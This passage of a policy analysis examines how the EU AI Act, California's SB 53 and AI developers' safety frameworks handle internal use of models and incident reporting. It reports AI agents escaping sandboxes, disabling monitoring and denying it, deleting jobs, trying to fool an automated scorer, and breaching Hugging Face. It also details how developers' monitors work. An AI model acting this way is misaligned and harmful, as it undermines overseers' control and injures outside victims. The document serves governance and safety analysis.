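Even if one of these routes works, a developer might invoke the Act's exclusions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems "specifically developed and put into service" with scientific research and development as their "sole purpose". An unreleased general-purpose model used for daily coding does not qualify, because the developer built it for many purposes, usually including sale, and an engineer who uses it to fix a payment page is not doing scientific research.

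Experiments on AI itself are harder to classify. Pistillo notes that Recital 25 distinguishes "product-oriented" research from scientific research, and uses REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, to tell them apart. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments or analysis under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research includes, for example, scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to deceive in order to study deception, or one built solely to investigate how neural networks compute. It would not cover a model that staff use to improve the training of the next commercial model.

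This analogy is limited, partly because scale is a poor test of whether research is scientific; Pistillo gives the Large Hadron Collider as a counterexample. Pistillo also cites a recital in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, under which scientific research includes technological development and privately funded work. A developer could use this recital to argue that building better AI is science. The developer would still have to show that science was the model's only purpose, which is implausible for a model that also writes production code or does legal work. The exemption is more plausible for a model used only for a safety team's experiments.

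Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before it reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo reads this as covering work done on a model before anyone deploys it, and Article 2(6) as covering research done with a model. Running a new snapshot through a capability test falls under Article 2(8). Asking the snapshot to rewrite the company's server scripts looks more like use, and is not obviously a test just because engineers may learn something about the model along the way.

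Article 2(8) does not settle the scope question, though, because its exclusion applies only until the model is placed on the market or the system is put into service. If "own use" includes staff use, the exclusion for an internal agent ends when staff in the EU first use it for work. The exclusion for the model inside the agent ends only when the developer places the model on the market, and whether that has happened depends on the disputed reading of Recital 97.

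Developers have a better argument in the definition of a general-purpose model. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Unlike Article 2(6), it does not require the research to be scientific or to be the model's only purpose. Recital 97 narrows the exclusion to models used solely for such activities, so a model that also maintains live products would not qualify. But a developer could again reply that a recital cannot change a definition. The European Commission's general questions and answers on the Act give developers some support, because they describe research and development before market release as outside the regulation, though they do not mention staff use.

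### When is an internal version a new model?

Many internal versions may be covered without any of these arguments, because the Commission's guidelines treat everything that one provider develops from the same large pre-training run as a single model. Pre-training is the stage of training that builds general capabilities. A version that the provider then fine-tunes, trains further or renames still counts as the same model.

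If a developer sells a chatbot in Europe, trains it further and gives the improved version only to staff, then under the Commission's approach the staff are using a model already on the market. The same applies to a "helpful-only" version. Whether the Act covers a model from a new pre-training run that the developer has not released in any form is still disputed. Outsiders may be unable to tell which case applies because, as the Service Desk acknowledges, the answer may depend on non-public details of training.

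The same approach can also delay a developer's duties. Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Service Desk notes that a model released now may still qualify for that deadline if it descends from an older pre-training run. For such a model, one early release means that the Act applies, but also that the developer has longer to comply.

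For a new model intended for release, the guidelines start the lifecycle at the large pre-training run and require the provider to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training will exceed 10^25 operations, which may be before training ends. The Commission could therefore know about a model before the provider's staff start using it.

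This fits awkwardly with Recital 97, under which the duties on models apply once they are on the market. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, notes that the Commission had promised guidance on how the duties apply during development, but that the guidelines offer no significant explanation. A developer that discovers an incident in the second week of staff use and plans to release the model in the sixth could argue that it has nothing to report yet. The Commission's emphasis on the whole lifecycle supports an immediate report, though less strongly for a model the developer never intends to release.

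### What the developer must report, and when

Under Article 55(1)(c), the provider of a model with systemic risk must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The provider reports to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

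1. a death or serious harm to someone's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

These thresholds are much lower than those in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, since one death is enough. But the EU definition covers only harm that has occurred, and it has no equivalent of California's category for deception.

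The Commission's guidelines apply the definition to models. The AI Office considers that the duty also covers "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and the exfiltration of a model's parameters (copying its weights out). This includes self-exfiltration, where the model copies itself. In the Commission's view, theft of weights is therefore reportable even if nobody is hurt, because such breaches bear on the provider's separate duties to control systemic risk and maintain cybersecurity. A developer could object that Article 3(49) does not list these breaches, and a court might agree.

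The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the deadlines. It is a voluntary document through which developers can show that they comply with the Act, and its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set a different deadline for each kind of incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

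| Incident | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or self-exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that a signatory must send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause. Developers that have not signed the Code have the same legal duty but no fixed deadlines, and must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means.

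The Code applies to models before their release. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits signatories to manage systemic risk during development "before and after" market placement. Their safety frameworks must take account of models they are developing or using as well as those they sell. They must also choose points at which to run quick evaluations, and may define those points by changes in who has access to the model or what it can do. A developer could reasonably choose the first use by staff as one of these points, but the Code does not require this.

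Signatories must also keep records before anything goes wrong, because the information that explains an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time they notice it. This matters for staff use, where an agent's logs may be the only evidence of what it did. Under the Code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, compares this principle to the EU's rules on notifying data breaches, but doubts whether it will hold in practice.

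Signing the Code does not settle whether the Act covers a purely internal model. The chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the market. A developer with one model on the market is clearly that model's provider, but it could still deny being the provider of another model it has never released.

### Enforcement since August 2026

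The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply. It can demand information, evaluate models, require a developer to reduce risks and order a model recalled from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that maximum far exceeds SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation.

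Recalling a model that was never on the market would achieve little, so the powers to demand information and require safeguards matter more for staff use. Developers submit incident reports through EU SEND, which the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* describe as a platform that protects confidentiality. As in California, the public may therefore never see a report about an internal model.

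The Commission proposed amendments to the Act on 19 November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The main proposal was to delay the rules for high-risk systems, because the technical standards developers need were not ready. The package would also give the AI Office more responsibility for systems built on general-purpose models. The AI Office already monitors such systems when the same company provides both the model and the system, as with an internal coding agent. The Commission's summary lists no change to the definition of placing on the market, the research exclusions or the duty to report serious incidents involving models.

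### Cases 1, 2 and 4 in the EU

Case 1, in which an engineer's agent switches off a logging check and denies it, is almost certainly not reportable, even if the Act fully covers the model. It caused none of the harms in Article 3(49). The only possible ground for reporting it is a serious cybersecurity breach, but the Commission's examples, cyberattacks and the exfiltration of weights, are much graver than disabling one logging check. The answer would change if the agent had disabled the check to copy out its own weights, and succeeded.

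California's law is stricter, since it may make Case 1 reportable as deception. Kwon and Casper explain that a developer that has signed the EU Code might still have to update its report to the AI Office on a released model if the episode materially undermined its earlier argument that the model was safe. The update would be a revised risk assessment, required only if the developer decides that the episode was important enough.

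Case 2, the same conduct in a test built to provoke it, is not reportable either, because nobody is harmed. If the model is new and staff have not begun to use it for work, Article 2(8) probably excludes the test from the Act. But the definition of a serious incident does not exempt such tests, so if one run on a model already on the market led to serious damage outside the company, the developer would have to report the damage.

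The intruder's theft of weights in Case 4 is not reportable in California. In the EU, on the Commission's reading, the theft is reportable if the Act covers the model, and a signatory to the Code has five days to send its first report. The answer therefore depends on which model the intruder took:

| Stolen model, assuming it exceeds the systemic-risk threshold | Does the developer have to report the theft? |
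|---|---|
| An internal version of a model already on the EU market | Yes, on the Commission's reading |
| A new model that the developer plans to release in the EU | Probably, though a developer could argue that the duty begins only at release |
| A new model with no planned release, used in work essential to a product sold in the EU | Yes, on the Commission's reading, but "essential" is open to dispute |
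| A new model with no planned release, used only for research outside the EU | Probably not |

Classifying the stolen model requires knowing which pre-training run produced it, whether the developer plans to release it, and what staff were using it for. When the theft is discovered, the developer may be the only one who knows all three.

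## What do developers' own frameworks say about internal use?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to employees' use of their models as "internal deployment" in their safety frameworks, which explain how they assess and limit severe risks. Google DeepMind and OpenAI also require safeguards or a review before some of the riskiest internal use begins. But none of the three promises to tell an outside body within days of an incident, beyond what the law already requires.

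Companies began publishing such frameworks voluntarily in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that twelve developers had one in its 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

### Which staff use counts as deployment

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, has the clearest wording. Its glossary defines internal deployments as "model releases restricted to Google employees for internal use". A narrower class, high-risk internal deployments, covers uses that could enable severe threats, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating machine learning research. An employee would be using an internal deployment whether they asked a new model to tidy a slide deck or to rewrite the company's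 access controls, but only the second use is likely to be high-risk.

This test depends on what staff do with the model. When Google DeepMind (2025) first extended its safety reviews to staff use, it referred to "large-scale" internal deployments. The newer wording could also cover one small team automating research, provided someone at Google classifies the work as high-risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to new or updated deployments that might reach a danger threshold not covered by existing safeguards. Its examples include "significant agents deployed only internally", if they substantially advance the capability frontier. Internal use can therefore count as deployment, but staff use of a slightly better model probably falls outside the framework. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, decides unclear cases.

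In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices meet SB 53 and the EU Code of Practice (OpenAI, 2026). The framework covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal deployment only "in some cases", which it does not specify, and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI has since given staff use more prominence in *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026 that treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external deployment.

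Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, distinguishes "internally deployed" from "publicly deployed" models. Anthropic's periodic risk reports must cover every publicly deployed model, but an internally deployed one only if Anthropic determines that its risks "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. The relevant risks are sabotage by a misaligned model in a high-stakes setting and the automation of research. Any model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies.

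Meta and xAI are also among METR's twelve developers. If they count as large frontier developers under SB 53, their legal frameworks must cover internal use, whatever their voluntary policies contain.

### What must happen before staff get a model

Once a model reaches one of the thresholds for machine learning research or misalignment in Google's framework, Google may begin high-risk internal deployment only after a governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. A model reaches the lowest of these thresholds when it is stealthy enough and aware enough of its surroundings that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control. At the higher thresholds, for models that greatly accelerate or automate AI research, staff must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low.

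Before a new model's first *external* deployment, Google promises to fully assess whether it has reached a threshold. Google also runs lighter checks on versions of a model after each round of later training and can use evidence about its own research progress. But staff could start using a new model for high-risk work before the full assessment, when nobody yet knows that the approval rule applies.

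Google's approval rule also does not cover misuse, such as an employee seeking help with a weapon. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient for that risk.

OpenAI's requirements depend on the kind of capability as well as its level. Its framework has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three categories:

- **Cybersecurity.** A model at the High level requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment".
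- **Biology and chemistry.** The High level requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment, but no equivalent step before staff use.
- **AI self-improvement.** The High level requires only security controls, such as protection of the weights.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a light rule for AI self-improvement, even though it defines the High threshold in terms of staff use. A model reaches High when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, welcomed its attention to misalignment during internal deployment but noted that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against such misalignment.

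OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release them. It promises to halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

Anthropic's policy has no fixed test that a model must pass before staff first use it. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions. The 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview was therefore a company practice that went beyond the policy's text. After staff have started using a model within the scope of the risk reports, Anthropic must explain in the next report how it decided to allow that use and whether the decision still looks reasonable.

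Earlier versions of the policy were formally stricter. According to GovAI, they committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with a mix of company plans and industry-wide recommendations. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. Outsiders now depend more on Anthropic's reports to judge whether its internal use is safe.

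### Who hears about an internal event

OpenAI's legal framework has the most explicit procedure for incidents. Under its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, staff triage possible incidents flagged by automated monitoring, employees or outsiders, investigate the cause, and then check whether any law requires a report. The plan covers more than legally reportable events, so OpenAI could record an incident without telling a regulator. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues. *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* (Kanchwala) reports that the six incidents OpenAI disclosed involved unreleased models during training and evaluation.

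Anthropic's escalation rules mainly concern breaches of its policy. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously, and the company must promptly notify its board if the report proves correct and involves a material safety risk. It "may" also notify the public. These rules might not apply when an agent deceives an engineer, because the deception does not necessarily mean the policy was breached. Anthropic also plans to reach what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development work and has AI search them for worrying conduct by people or models.

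Google's framework provides for updating safety cases after incidents, but under "post-market monitoring", a term that fits products better than staff use. Google "aims" to share information with governments if a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. A serious incident involving a model below that level would not trigger the commitment. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that version, criticises its thin governance section and limited accountability to outsiders.

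| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does internal use count as deployment? | Yes, but risk reports must cover an internal model only if it poses significantly greater risk | Yes for significant internal agents; the legal framework covers internal use "in some cases" | Yes, with a separate class for high-risk use |
| What must happen before staff use? | No fixed test; a later report reviews the decision | Misalignment safeguards before large-scale use at High cyber capability; safeguards during development at Critical | Approval of high-risk use once a model reaches a research or misalignment threshold |
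| Which internal events do staff record or escalate? | Suspected policy breaches and noteworthy departures from described safeguards | Possible AI safety incidents, under a response plan | Incidents relevant to a risk assessment; no separate procedure for staff use |
| Who outside is told? | The public, every three to six months, or within 30 days of identifying a significantly riskier internal model | Authorities, where the law requires it; the public, about major deployments | Governments, if a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated public risk |

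In Case 1, where a coding agent disables a logging check and denies it, OpenAI's response plan would probably lead staff to investigate. Anthropic might discuss the event in its next risk report, and Google might take it into account when reassessing a model's risk. None of the three companies would necessarily report it to a regulator. Anthropic's 30-day deadline would not guarantee disclosure either, because the 30 days start when the company decides that a model is significantly riskier, not when an incident occurs.

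### Anthropic's risk reports and METR's review

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed information about internal use. In February 2026 it released a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, which it had concluded was below its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic (2026) explains that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that a model had reached that threshold, and that doing so depended on more subjective judgments than the company would like. It had therefore promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

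The current policy requires Anthropic to produce these reports, previously occasional, every three to six months. Each report must describe the capabilities and behaviour of every model within scope, the safeguards around it and the risk that remains, and explain why Anthropic believes the benefits justify that risk. The company may remove trade secrets, personal information or details that could help someone cause harm, but it must acknowledge each redaction and try to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full version.

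These reports can reveal events that no incident law would. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 report included the employee's agent that deleted a large number of computing jobs, although it caused no death, injury or catastrophic loss. But the reports appear only every few months, so they are of little use to a regulator trying to contain a problem.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October, examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher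 level of risk.

That is weaker support than the shared conclusion suggests. An argument that relies on limited capability weakens as models become more capable, and METR doubted the evidence that would have to replace it. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report also led METR to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The policy encourages such reviews but requires them only in limited circumstances, such as when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions prevent outsiders from properly assessing Anthropic's conclusions. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI-driven research has dramatically accelerated progress. By then, the argument from limited capability would no longer hold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust,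 a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review earlier.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A reviewer who reads a finished report depends on what the developer noticed and wrote down. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had gone further and given six METR staff access similar to employees'. It compared the six to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

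OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, and two groups that study how models work internally, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Embedded evaluators could learn about an event like Case 1 even if the developer decided not to report it. That depends on their access to logs and, at OpenAI, on whether the event falls within the agreed scope. Control over publication also matters. Narrow redactions may protect a trade secret without hiding an incident, but a delay could make a warning useless even if the evaluator eventually published it in full. These arrangements are voluntary, though some proposals would make them compulsory.

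### OpenAI's pause and new monitoring

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's models circumvented their isolation controls during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI made its largest changes of 2026 after this failure. Separately, OpenAI determined on 7 August that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity.

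OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes the company's response to the breach. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the post appeared, as were many of Astra's other research workloads.

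According to the post, OpenAI had also focused its earlier monitoring on staff use and frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored every training run or other use of a model with tools. It therefore monitored testing less closely than staff use, and the breach occurred during a test.

The new monitoring works in several steps:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces one at a time.
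2. Suspicious activity goes to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. Unless those teams can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

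OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as one called Sol. For Astra, the requirement covers every use with tools, including use by staff. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work.

These rules work on a much shorter timescale than any incident law, but they only require an internal response. OpenAI's teams must stop a suspicious agent within 30 minutes, but the rules don't require them to tell California about it. Still, a developer that investigates within half an hour has a weaker case for needing 15 days to learn the basic facts.

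OpenAI's written framework has been slower to change. In 2025 the company expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical capability. On 18 August, eleven days after identifying Astra as possibly Critical, it was still planning the revision. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. At the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said a framework to codify this was in progress.

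By November OpenAI had set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes training environments without internet access and an automatic halt if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order.

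### When a voluntary promise becomes a legal one

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so a developer that breaks a promise about staff use may also break the law. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of doing this.

The first complaint, in February 2026, concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had classified as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended to require those safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without direction. It said its tests indicated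 that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

The dispute is over the rule on "large-scale internal deployment". In the framework's table, the column listing required safeguards contains no condition about autonomy. The phrase OpenAI relied on, "in conjunction with", appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. OpenAI can argue that each safeguard addresses the risk beside it, so the condition applies to the safeguard too. But the critics' reading, that the safeguards are required without that condition, is more natural. The Midas Project also questioned whether OpenAI could show that the model lacked autonomy, and OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxies.

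If the critics are right, the rule would have applied as soon as OpenAI's staff began using the model on a large scale, which could have been before the release date. An outsider would have had no obvious way to find out when that happened.

The second complaint, in September, concerned the newer legal framework, which sorts risks into tiers from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project alleged OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, and the Midas Project pointed out that this framework does not assess loss of control.

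OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The framework's wording partly supports this defence. OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. But it does say that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks and documents the results of its assessments in model reports. The complaint is therefore strongest on loss of control, which is also the category most relevant to staff use.

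The two complaints also involve different documents. OpenAI now names the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its SB 53 framework and uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that may go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate compliance document, so its promise to publish an analysis of a riskier internal model within 30 days may not be enforceable under the framework duty unless that document repeats it.

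Keeping voluntary rules separate from the binding document lets developers try stricter rules without risking a penalty when they fall short, but it also gives them a reason to keep the binding document vague. A regulator could check whether OpenAI had put safeguards in place before large-scale internal deployment, but would struggle to prove a breach of a framework that covers staff use only "in some cases".

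## Which incidents have arisen inside developers, and who had to report them?

The incidents that developers have disclosed from ordinary staff use mostly involved models disrupting the developer's own work. The known cases of models breaking into other companies' systems come mainly from testing and training. In the most serious case, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach.

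### Incidents during staff use

OpenAI runs one of the first large-scale checks on how agents behave when a developer's own staff use them, which it described in March 2026 in *How we monitor internal coding agents*. The monitor is an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, according to Tarre (2026) in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. It reviews each session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning, and sends human reviewers anything that seems to conflict with the user's intent or the company's rules. The system reviews tens of millions of interactions, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*.

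OpenAI wrote that it had so far seen no evidence of "motivations beyond the original task", such as self-preservation or scheming. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought this conflicted with evidence later in the same post, and suggested that OpenAI perhaps meant only that its models had no long-term goals. The commenter also doubted that a scheming model would report itself to its developer.

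Even if OpenAI is right about motives, its agents could still cause a reportable incident. SB 53's deception clause applies only if a model deceived its developer in order to subvert a control. An agent that hides a forbidden shortcut so it can finish a coding task may meet that condition, even though it has no other motive.

On 20 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a more serious case, in which it had paused an unreleased model that left its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub (KQED, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Dean W. Ball of OpenAI was apparently referring to this model when he wrote of issues seen in "the internal deployment of an unreleased model", a remark quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*. Another OpenAI employee called it a "well loved system" and said that taking it down had slowed internal work.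 Although the model had escaped a control, SB 53 did not require a report on these facts, because nobody was hurt and neither account describes the model deceiving OpenAI.

In October OpenAI reported that internally deployed agents were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This is the closest real counterpart to Case 1, in which a coding agent switches off a logging check and denies it. The deception clause might apply if an agent did this during real work and concealed it, but the clause would exempt the result if OpenAI's researchers found the weakness in a test built to look for it.

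Two incidents are known from staff use at Anthropic. In one, cluster jobs were deleted, and in the other, an early Mythos Preview shut down evaluations. Both were destructive, but the company's accounts do not show that either was deceptive. Neither injured anyone, so neither fits any of SB 53's four categories.

Less information is available about other developers. KQED reported in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, but noted that the lack of disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta and others did not prove they had none. Meta has since disclosed some. The number of known incidents therefore depends partly on which companies monitor their models and publish what they find.

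### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026 while taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. It had confined the agents to sandboxes meant to have no internet access, but they got out, found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet, and used them to break in.

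OpenAI's technical report of 26 August attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never intended to release. The model was about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, was also involved. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that the research model accounted for about 95% of the agents and Sol for about 5%.

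OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to message each other through a shared internal service, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks they couldn't solve in the intended way, so they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues believe they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. This difference matters under SB 53.

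According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found that they had also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Other victims included a customer of the cloud company Modal. The agents took over that customer's application and used it as a base. OpenAI's statement that the incident had not affected customer data referred to OpenAI's own customers.

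Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face suspected an AI agent acting on its own. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, according to Dubach, and disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

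On 19 July an alert at OpenAI revealed that agents were attacking its research systems. Investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realised they were investigating the same agents. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, puts the delay at roughly ten days from the intrusion.

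### The warnings OpenAI had

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and identified the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

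A week later the agents overloaded the shared service, and it went down. OpenAI found that the agents had gained administrator access to the service, took it offline on 5 July and closed the gaps it knew about. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response in early July did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, though its responders had identified the board on 27 June. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, so if an on-call engineer's knowledge counts as the company's, the 15 days could start well before any executive hears of the problem. New York's 72-hour rule would leave even less time for senior staff to find out.

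### Was the breach evaluation, training or staff use?

The July breach happened during evaluation, but similar behaviour had already appeared in training. OpenAI traces the first message board to training runs in May. In those runs, agents also used exposed Hugging Face credentials, once to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack, but outsiders' accounts were evidently at risk during training too.

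Public officials have described the event differently. A coalition of 15 states claims that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Congressman Ro Khanna blamed reinforcement learning, a training method. His explanation is consistent with OpenAI's finding that cheating and serious unauthorised communication increased over a training run that contributed to the main model. "Released" is harder to defend, because only a small number of OpenAI staff used the experimental model, for internal research.

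That limited research use does not make the breach an incident of employee use, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, not doing work for an employee.

They also ran without the monitoring that OpenAI already applied to most internal coding work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when running with the standing instructions and software used in ChatGPT.

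The breach is therefore poor evidence of how often an engineer's coding agent would attack another company, or of whether OpenAI would notice. But OpenAI's estimates come from tests it ran itself after the breach, and staff don't always use a model in its product configuration.

The breach shows that a model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it, and that the victim may notice the harm before the developer does. The breach is also relevant to staff use because the agents escaped through a shared internal service. An agent working for an employee may have access to similar services, often with broader permissions than a test sandbox allows.

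### Other cases that came to light

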